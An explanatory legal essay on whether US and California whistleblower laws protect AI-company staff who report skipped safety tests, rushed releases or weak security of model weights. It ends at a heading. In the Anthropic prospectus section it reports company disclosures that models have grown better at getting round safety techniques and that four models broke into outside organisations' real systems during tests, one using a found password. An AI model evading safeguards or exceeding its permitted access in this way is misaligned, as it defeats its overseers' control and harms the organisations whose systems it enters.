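# Whistleblower protection for reports of poor risk management, rushed releases and weak security at AI developers

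## What does whistleblower law protect, and why do AI safety reports fit it badly?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. The standard case is an employee who sees the employer break the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could fire that person, others would probably keep quiet. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a 2025 guide from the Institute for Law & AI, justifies these laws solely on the ground that the public's interest in having its laws enforced is worth some interference with an employer's freedom to choose its staff.

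Employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, learn things that outsiders can hardly find out. They may know that colleagues skipped a safety test, that managers brought a release forward to keep up with a rival, or that too many people can copy the model. Much of American whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, but these things are often not crimes, and lawmakers have written few rules on how AI developers must test, release or guard their models. A California statute, SB 53, has protected some reports by AI workers since 1 January 2026, and members of Congress have proposed federal protections. Workers whom SB 53 doesn't cover depend on laws that legislators wrote with other industries in mind.

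### What a whistleblower statute has to settle

Whistleblower statutes define whom they protect, what those people may report, to whom they may report it, and what they can recover if their employer retaliates. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a comparison of federal statutes by the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, shows that these terms vary widely. Some statutes cover only current and former employees, while others extend to applicants, interns and volunteers. Some protect a report only if it goes to Congress or to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, while others protect public statements. Workers have 30 days to complain of retaliation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits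 retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief.

A worker has to get through all four, so someone who accurately reports a crime to the wrong recipient may have no protection.

A report is protected if the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act, for example, a worker at a food plant makes a protected report by telling the regulator that the plant is breaking federal food-safety rules. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other harm that the employer imposes because of a protected report. It is retaliation if the company fires the food worker for calling the regulator, but not if it closes the whole plant for lack of orders.

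The reasonable belief test protects people whose reports turn out to be mistaken, as long as they sincerely believed them and had adequate grounds. An accountant who reports a string of invoices that look forged keeps her protection even if investigators later find an innocent explanation. The Ombuds office's *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* include an objective version of this test and the rule that a whistleblower's motive should not matter.

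For AI, the most important distinction in whistleblower law is between violation-based and danger-based protection. Violation-based protection covers only reports that someone has broken or is breaking a law or rule. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code § 1102.5, for example, protects an employee who tells a manager or a government agency that the company is dumping solvent in breach of a state regulation. Danger-based protection covers reports of serious danger even where nobody has broken a law. Railroad workers have it, so a track inspector can report a hazardous stretch of line without first identifying a regulation that it breaches.

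The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report a violation of any law, rule or regulation, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as quoted in *Whistleblower Protections* (2026). They can report to a wide range of people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, managers and even journalists.

### A patchwork for private employers

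No comparable statute covers private employers in general. Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time and for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to that rule. Hesch writes in *Whistleblower Rights and Protections* that before these exceptions multiplied, at-will employees who spoke out risked losing their jobs and being shut out of their industry for good, so most people stayed silent.

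Congress and the states have now made many exceptions, but one industry and one subject at a time. The US Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal statutes. It also reports that a compilation of state provisions against retaliation has over 1,400 entries. None of the federal statutes is about AI, and the Ombuds office says that tech workers have no dedicated statute. They may be able to use workplace-safety law, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their report concerns corporate misconduct covered by that Act. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) says that AI workers are therefore left trying to make their concerns relevant to securities law.

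This patchwork of laws leaves odd gaps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices and invites reports of companies that mislead customers about their products. Yet its officials told GAO that the commission has no statutory authority to protect the people who make these reports from retaliation, and OSHA cannot take up their complaints either. An engineer in California could fall back on § 1102.5, which covers violations of federal law reported to a government agency, but an engineer doing the same job in another state might have no similar protection.

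Where no statute applies, a fired worker can still sue on the ground that the firing violated a clearly established public policy. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says this claim might succeed for someone fired for reporting a serious AI risk. But LawAI points out that the outcome depends so much on how the court reads the facts that even a lawyer will struggle to predict it. Employees therefore have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether they will be protected.

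### Reports of danger where no law is broken

LawAI illustrates the gap with a hypothetical. Suppose a safety test shows that a model, after some jailbreaking (prompting designed to get round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the test wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 protects the employee only if the release broke a law or regulation, and it quite possibly did not.

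The reasonable belief test protects engineers who reasonably, though wrongly, believe that their company has broken a rule, but it offers much less protection to those who know that no rule exists.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give a less clear-cut example. An internal evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure to match its rivals' latest releases, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get round, and misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might succeed with a charge after a disaster, because some American criminal statutes are very broad, but that before a disaster it is highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. Writing before SB 53 became law, they doubted that an employee fired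 for reporting it would have any legal recourse. If the company had hurried and used weak safeguards but made no false statements, the employee would have even less basis for claiming that it broke the law.

The obvious fix is to give AI workers the danger-based protection that federal employees already have. Only a few states have such a standard for workers in general, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a non-profit that supports employees of frontier developers. LawAI cites Illinois, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York.

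Extending whistleblower protection to AI safety reports raises two serious worries. LawAI concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's trade secrets by hiring away one well-placed employee, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. These risks seem manageable, since a statute can limit protection for danger reports to those sent to a designated government office that handles them securely.

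The other worry, that an AI risk may not count as "specific", is harder to answer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers this problem for contractors on a possible government project to build human-level AI. Federal contractors are already protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger". But a contractor may find such a danger difficult to prove, because experts disagree widely about AI risks and nobody can say with much confidence what form the harm would take or when it would come. Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that courts have not read the decades-old standard as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

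Both can be right because they concern different words. The courts' reading, as Sayidali and colleagues report it, settles how large the danger must be but leaves open how definite it must be. Many AI safety reports are weak on the second point. For example, an employee who says that nobody ran a test is reporting that the company does not know whether the model is dangerous.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

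AI workers made the complaint about violation-based law themselves in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It came a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind among the thirteen signatories. Seven gave their names, including the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

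The signers argue that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they know with governments. They see current and former employees as among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively. They say confidentiality agreements stop these employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower protections do not help much "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

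They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
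- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise such concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signers claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only while no adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that people should use such a process first once it was available.

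All four requests went to companies rather than a legislature. Even if a company had agreed, an employee would still have needed some legal basis for holding it to that promise. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. Neither is a regulator or an independent organisation, which the signers had specifically wanted.

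Eleven of the thirteen signers came from one company, so the letter is weak evidence of how the rest of the industry treated its staff. But its legal point does not depend on where the signers worked, and LawAI made the same point about California's statute the following year.

### The California expert report

The most official version of that point is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill, and asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting report, published in June 2025, takes no position on any particular bill, and its recommendations on whistleblowers are correspondingly soft.

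They asked whether protection should extend beyond employees to contractors and other third parties. They thought this would bring more accountability but would also require extra reporting channels and legal arrangements from developers. They observed that many existing laws centre on violations, and gave the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which may clearly create a risk without breaking any existing law. Policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of conduct, they wrote, perhaps borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. They mentioned a company's board or a designated government body as possible recipients of reports, and asked mainly for clarity about the process, with secure and possibly anonymous channels.

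They did not address the fourth question. In a footnote, they call enforcement and the interplay with non-disclosure agreements essential, but say they deliberately did not explore either. The report therefore offers support for widening what people may disclose, but almost none for any particular remedy.

Elsewhere in their report, Bommasani and colleagues showed why insiders matter so much in this industry, citing a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about their efforts to reduce them. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report came out.

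### Three memos

A hypothetical engineer works at a large frontier developer in California. The company has published a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The engineer writes three memos. The example leaves their recipients open for now because legal protection often depends on who receives a report.

According to the risk memo, the company ran only three of the five tests promised in its safety framework, and its monitoring misses much of its own staff's use of the model. This is close to the example in the California report, because the company has departed from its own published policy. The engineer needs to know whether that has any legal consequences.

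Suppose an AI company's release memo shows that it ran every test it had promised, but cut them short because a rival's launch moved the release forward by three weeks. An engineer there thinks the results are less reliable than they should be. She cannot name a skipped test or a dangerous result, so a law that protects only reports of violations gives her very little protection.

The security memo is about the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. The engineer reports that 400 people can copy them and that nobody reviews the access logs. She knows of no theft, but with nobody reading the logs, it is unclear how anyone at the company would know of one. Outsiders are unlikely to spot the problem. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether leading developers follow certain practices at all, including access controls and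 insider threat detection.

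## What would the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts protect at an AI company?

The engineer's best argument under federal law may be that the company misled its shareholders, though none of the three memos mentions them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Both Acts protect people who report that investors were deceived. Congress did not have dangerous technology in mind, so an AI worker can use these Acts only by showing that a safety failure is also a fraud, or at least a breach of the rules on what companies tell investors.

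### What Sarbanes-Oxley covers

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. § 1514A) bans retaliation against whistleblowers by companies that have registered a class of securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and bonds, or that must file regular reports with it. These are mostly companies listed on a stock exchange. The current text, which OSHA publishes as *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also covers any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in the listed company's consolidated accounts. Congress added those words in 2010. The original text, in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), did not mention subsidiaries. This matters for AI because a listed parent may run its AI lab as a separate company.

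An employee can report conduct that he or she reasonably believes to be any of the following:

- mail fraud, a scheme to get money or property by deception that uses the post (18 U.S.C. § 1341)
- wire fraud, the same thing done by phone, email or internet (§ 1343)
- bank fraud (§ 1344)
- securities fraud, a scheme to cheat people in connection with a listed company's securities (§ 1348)
- a breach of any rule or regulation of the SEC
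- a breach of any federal law relating to fraud against shareholders

The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts protect people who report certain violations of the law. An engineer who shows that a model can help someone build a weapon has not reported one of those violations unless somebody also committed fraud or broke an SEC rule.

Employers have argued that the words "fraud against shareholders" limit every item on the list. The federal appeals court in Denver rejected that argument in *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), so a report of wire fraud against customers can count even if no shareholder loses anything. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019) that another item, "rule or regulation", covers only the SEC's own rules and not the statutes it enforces.

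The employee may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The list does not include state officials, journalists or the public. An engineer who wrote only to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, might not be protected either, because the institute describes itself as non-regulatory.

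Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to supervisors, which makes it much more useful because most people tell their boss about a problem before they tell anyone else. An ordinary internal memo can be a protected report if it concerns a subject the Act covers.

### Dodd-Frank covers more employers but only one recipient

Dodd-Frank added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids any "employer", listed or not, from retaliating against a whistleblower who reports a possible violation of the securities laws. Private companies can violate those laws because they sell shares to venture investors and often let employees sell theirs. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million by lying about its technology. An employee who had reported the lies to the SEC could have relied on section 21F.

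Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission". The Court gave no weight to the SEC's view that the Act also protected employees who reported only internally.

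Under rules that the SEC revised in 2020, Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they reported to the agency in writing beforehand. Suppose an engineer at a private developer sends a memo to her manager, loses her job and then writes to the SEC. She has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank for the firing. She would have one if she had written to the SEC first and the company had fired her for that.

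The Supreme Court has said that Dodd-Frank can protect an employee of a listed company who reports a concern both to the SEC and in an internal memo, even if the company fires her for the memo. Protection is less certain at a private company, because Dodd-Frank covers internal reports only where Sarbanes-Oxley or another securities law requires or protects them, and Sarbanes-Oxley mostly doesn't apply to private companies.

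Dodd-Frank also offers larger remedies and, for some tips, a cash award. A separate SEC rule limits confidentiality agreements that would keep people from contacting the agency. None of this helps someone who reported the problem only to the company.

### When is a belief in fraud reasonable?

Both Acts use the reasonable belief test. Courts ask what someone with the employee's training and knowledge could reasonably have believed, so they should not expect an engineer to understand securities law as well as a securities lawyer would.

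The most generous reading comes from *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). Two employees of Parexel, which runs drug trials for pharmaceutical firms, complained to managers that colleagues were falsifying clinical data, and said the company punished them for it. An administrative law judge dismissed their case, but the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals under section 806, revived it. The Board held that employees don't have to name the law they think the company is breaking or prove the elements of fraud, such as intent or the importance of the lie to investors. They may report a violation that has not happened yet if they reasonably think it is about to. The Board also dropped its earlier requirement that a report relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws.

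Christian Nielsen, a fire-safety engineer at a subsidiary of the large engineering firm AECOM, complained that a colleague was approving fire-safety designs without proper review. After the company fired him, he argued that this practice defrauded AECOM's shareholders by exposing the company to serious risks they didn't know about. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed with the Board that a report need not relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed law. But it ruled against Nielsen, writing that an employee's belief cannot be "wholly untethered" from the listed laws and finding the link between unreviewed designs and shareholder fraud too remote.

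The difference between these cases is better explained by how directly the falsehood affected someone financially than by how dangerous the conduct was, since bad fire-safety designs can kill people just as falsified drug data can. Parexel sold clinical data, so false data cheated its customers. Nielsen had to argue that one colleague's shortcuts would eventually matter to the shareholders of a company with tens of thousands of employees.

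Reports about AI evaluations could be protected or unprotected. An engineer's report that colleagues invented test results which the company then showed to customers looks like the one in Sylvester, while a report that a reviewer signed off on a model without reading the results looks like the one in Nielsen.

In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, required reports to relate "definitively and specifically" to the listed wrongs. It took that test from the Board, which abandoned it two years later in *Sylvester*. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, courts also owe agencies less deference, so judges need to follow *Sylvester* only if they find its reasoning persuasive. An engineer who writes plainly that the company is misleading investors, and explains how, avoids most of this dispute.

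### Outside testers and other contractors

Much AI safety work happens at outside firms that test models or supply people to rate the models' answers. Section 806 forbids retaliation by a listed company or its "contractor, subcontractor, or agent". It was long unclear whether this protected the contractor's own staff.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that employees of private contractors can also sue under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds had to file reports with the SEC but, as is usual for mutual funds, had no employees. If the Act had protected only people whom the funds employed directly, nobody who could see a fraud firsthand would have had protection.

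The dissenters worried that a babysitter could now bring a federal case against parents who worked for a listed company. The majority thought such suits unlikely and left the exact limits open, and lower courts have since tried to define them. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to protect a man who reported that his employer, a contractor, was overbilling its listed client. The judge reasoned that Congress had meant to stop fraud by public companies, and that here the public company was the victim.

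An outside tester who finds that a listed developer is publishing false results therefore has a good claim to protection, even if her own employer, rather than the developer, fires her. It is less clear whether a private developer counts as a "contractor" because it sells models to a listed company. Its staff would need to show that the fraud concerned the listed customer's investors, or something close to it, and most safety complaints about the developer's own model would not show that.

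### The bridge from a safety failure to a fraud

Wilson and colleagues observed that AI workers have to make their concerns relevant to securities law. The usual way to do so is an argument with three premises:

1. The company tells investors that it manages a certain risk.
2. The employee knows that it does not.
3. The gap is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it.

If all three conditions hold, the company is misleading investors, and an employee who reports this is reporting a kind of wrongdoing that both Acts cover. But the condition that looks easiest to meet may be the hardest, and any of the three can fail.

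#### What has the company told investors?

The best test so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Its risk factors section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

Anthropic's disclosures to investors contain mostly warnings rather than promises. The company says that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). It also says that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, and that they could weaken its systems or the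 training of later models if they misbehaved (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It says the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they share its aims "may decline". Mills adds that autonomous work may outpace the people who review it.

This candour weakens the link between a safety report and a securities violation. An employee who reports that monitoring can't keep up with the models is confirming what the company has already told its shareholders. The more frankly a developer warns about a weakness, the harder it is to accuse the developer of hiding it, even though the warning makes the weakness no less dangerous.

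A warning can still mislead if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it allegedly already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over this, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question. So a warning that "reviewers may fail to keep up" could mislead if managers know that reviewers fell behind months ago. Anthropic did disclose some things that had already happened. According to Mills, it admitted that four of its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, one of them using a password it had found.

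Positive statements about safety help the employee only if they are specific. Anthropic refers on the cover of its prospectus to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Courts tend to treat such phrases as "puffery", too vague for investors to rely on. The Second Circuit took that view in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), where an insurer had praised its own integrity and said it had policies for complying with the law. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prominent AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely and concludes that the company wants to sound as normal as possible, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. If so, the filing contains fewer promises that an employee could hold the company to.

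Documents outside the prospectus may provide better evidence. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and sets out what they must contain and when outsiders review them. The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements made "in connection with" the sale of securities, and courts have applied it to press releases and other public statements that investors can be expected to read. A company that says it ran five tests when it ran three has made a false statement of fact.

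"We believe that the risk is low" is a harder case because it is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. A developer that calls a model low-risk without having run the relevant tests seems to be in a similar position.

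Silence is safer for the company because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that saying nothing about a subject does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, though half-truths do. A developer that has never described its access controls therefore does not breach that part of the rule by staying silent about them.

#### What does the employee know?

Under *Sylvester*, the employee needs a reasonable belief, not proof. This helps safety engineers a lot, because they rarely see the whole company. An engineer may know that her team did not run a test, but not that another team ran it or that the board decided to replace it with a better one.

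The main difficulty for an engineer is that she must have believed, when she made the report, that the company was breaking one of the laws listed in Sarbanes-Oxley. Many engineers who complain about a skipped test are thinking about people who might get hurt. If she first claims that shareholders were deceived after she is fired, when a lawyer suggests it, the employer will say she never held the required belief. She doesn't have to cite a statute, but it helps if she states in her memo who is being misled and by which statement.

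#### Would investors care?

The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the information available. For an event that may or may not happen, courts weigh how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that perhaps no insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. But shareholders can lose only what they put in, which limits the magnitude of their loss. Suppose that a skipped test raises the yearly chance of an incident that would bankrupt a developer from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The shareholders' expected loss rises by 0.2% of the company's value. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $2 billion a year, which is less than its market value might change on an ordinary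 day. The calculation is the same whether the incident would kill fifty people or fifty thousand, because shareholders lose their whole investment either way.

Securities law is a bad substitute for whistleblower protection based on danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little in the filing about risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, so the complaint applies more to the law that requires it than to the company.

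The employee has one good reply, which is that some developers sell safety as part of their product. Ortutay notes that Anthropic appeals to business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and the company's charter names responsible AI development as its public benefit. Anthropic could lose customers well before any accident if evidence emerged that its safety work was partly for show. A safety failure there is therefore more closely tied to shareholders' interests than Nielsen's fire-safety reviews were at AECOM.

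#### A real correction

An episode at Anthropic shows how the argument might go in practice. In February 2026 the company published its first Risk Report, which rated the risk from its models as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Risk Report had not considered the platforms those contractors used. Anthropic published a correction and now says the risk at the time was low rather than very low.

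If an employee had noticed the missing filters and told her manager, she would have had good evidence against a specific public statement by the company. But a change from "very low" to "low" might not interest many investors, especially as staff who reviewed conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that anyone knew of the gap when the report came out, so it looks like an honest mistake, which isn't fraud. Her position would have been much stronger if managers had read her memo and left the report unchanged.

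Because Anthropic was still private in February, she could not have relied on Sarbanes-Oxley for a memo to her manager in any case.

### Two ways to avoid the hardest premise

Some safety reports can fall within the Sarbanes-Oxley list even if the developer made no false statement to investors. If the developer lied to its customers, the employee can report wire fraud. Suppose its sales staff falsely tell a hospital that the model passed all five tests, and the hospital signs a contract partly for that reason. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that using a material lie to get someone to make a deal can be wire fraud even if the fraudster did not mean to cause a financial loss. This may be the most promising route for safety engineers, because customers often ask specific questions about testing and get specific answers.

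The other possibility is a breach of SEC rules on "disclosure controls", the procedures that a listed company must have for getting important information to the managers who decide what to tell investors. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including one that it had no proper way to collect complaints of workplace misconduct and pass them to those managers. The SEC didn't allege that Activision had misled anyone about workplace misconduct. By the same logic, an engineer could report that the results of failed safety tests never reach the people who draft the company's risk factors.

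SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that this theory had no obvious limit, since almost anything that happens at a company might interest some investor. A court could well agree, but the employee would only have to show that she reasonably believed there was a breach, and a published SEC settlement on similar facts is decent support for that belief.

### Which developers does Sarbanes-Oxley cover now?

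Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been a public company for many years, as have Meta and Microsoft. xAI came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2026 through its owner, SpaceX, which went public that June, soon after the two merged. The offering raised $75 billion (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic, the newest addition, sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026. The final version is dated 18 November, and the shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, according to Financer's guide *Anthropic IPO*. An Anthropic employee who reports suspected fraud to a manager now has federal protection that she probably would not have had in October.

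Someone who reported a problem before the company's listing and loses her job after it has an arguable claim, because the Act restricts what a covered company may do and sets no date for the report. She would still need to show that the conduct she reported was on the Act's list at the time. Wire fraud was, but many SEC rules did not yet apply to the company.

OpenAI is still private. It confirmed a confidential IPO filing in June 2026 (Barmann, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

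Section 806 covers a company only once it has registered its securities or has to file reports, so filing for an offering isn't enough. Elsewhere in Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress defined "issuer" to include companies whose filing for an offering has not yet taken effect, but it left those words out of section 806. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI probably doesn't bring OpenAI under the section either. Microsoft has included a share of OpenAI's losses in its accounts without consolidating the company, and it would be a stretch to say that this makes OpenAI a covered affiliate.

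Dodd-Frank does cover OpenAI's employees. EconoTimes reported that the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it is making statements to investors. An employee who thinks some of those statements about safety are false can report them to the SEC and be protected. If she reports them only to her manager, neither Act is likely to protect her.

Courts have refused to apply section 806 to people who work abroad, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., did in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022). Google DeepMind's researchers in London will therefore mostly have to rely on British law.

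### The three memos at a listed and a private developer

The risk memo has the best chance of protection. At a listed developer, the engineer is protected when she sends it to her manager if she reasonably believes that the company has misled investors or customers. Whether her belief is reasonable depends largely on what the company has published. If it stated in a risk report that it ran all five tests, it made a false statement of fact about its main product, and her belief looks reasonable. If it only promised the tests in its safety framework, she has to argue that it never meant to run them, or that investors took the promise as a description of what it was doing. The company will cite *Nielsen* in response. Her point about monitoring is weaker if the prospectus already warns that reviewers may not keep up.

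Neither Act would protect the same memo to the same manager at a private developer. To be protected, the employee would have to write to the SEC before the company punished her, and identify what it had told the people buying its shares.

The release memo is weak on both counts. The company ran every test it had promised, so she can't point to a false statement unless it also claimed that the tests were thorough or took a certain time. Investors also already know about the pressure. Mills quotes Anthropic's admission that its success depends on building the best models and that their capabilities may outrun its safety measures. A shareholder might welcome the earlier launch. Sending the memo to the SEC instead of her manager doesn't fix these problems, because they lie in its content.

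It is easiest to show that investors would care about the security memo, because the model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and a rival with a copy would avoid the cost of training. The engineer still needs a statement by the company that the poor security contradicts. A listed developer has to describe in its annual reports how it handles cybersecurity risk, though Anthropic listed so recently that it has not yet filed one. If a developer writes there that it restricts access to its models and monitors who uses them, that statement would look false when 400 people have access and nobody reads the logs. A private developer may have told its investors about security only in answer to their questions, and the engineer may never have seen those exchanges.

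## When is a report of inadequate risk assessment, monitoring or mitigation protected?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned some of the promises that AI developers make about safety into legal duties. An employee who reports a broken promise may therefore be reporting a violation of state law, without having to argue that anyone deceived investors. The Act also protects some employees who report a grave danger even if nobody has broken a law.

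Two sections of the California Labor Code protect these reports, but they cover different people. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports a violation. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, also protects reports of danger, but only those made by a "covered employee", someone whose job involves dealing with certain severe risks. Some critics of SB 53 confuse the two sections, which makes the Act look narrower than it is.

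### Reports of a violation

Under California's version of the reasonable belief test, section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can give the information to a government agency, someone with authority over her, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing.

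Until 2026 this rarely helped AI safety staff, because there was hardly any AI safety law for a company to break. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created several duties that matter for reports about risk:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large one may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework either. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.
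- A frontier developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

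The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it manages risks from its staff's use of its models. But the Act doesn't specify how many tests a company must run or how good its monitoring must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these plans. The developer therefore sets many of the rules that its employees can report it for breaking.

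Even so, the Act closes part of the gap that Bullock and Arnold described. The employee in their cyberattack example probably has some legal recourse in California now, because a company that publicly misdescribes its test results may well be misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

California's courts have also read § 1102.5 broadly. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), an appeals court held that an employee can be protected without telling the employer that he thinks it is breaking a particular law. The state's Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This matters at AI companies, where the manager who receives a memo about skipped tests may be the one who decided to skip them.

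### Which companies have these duties?

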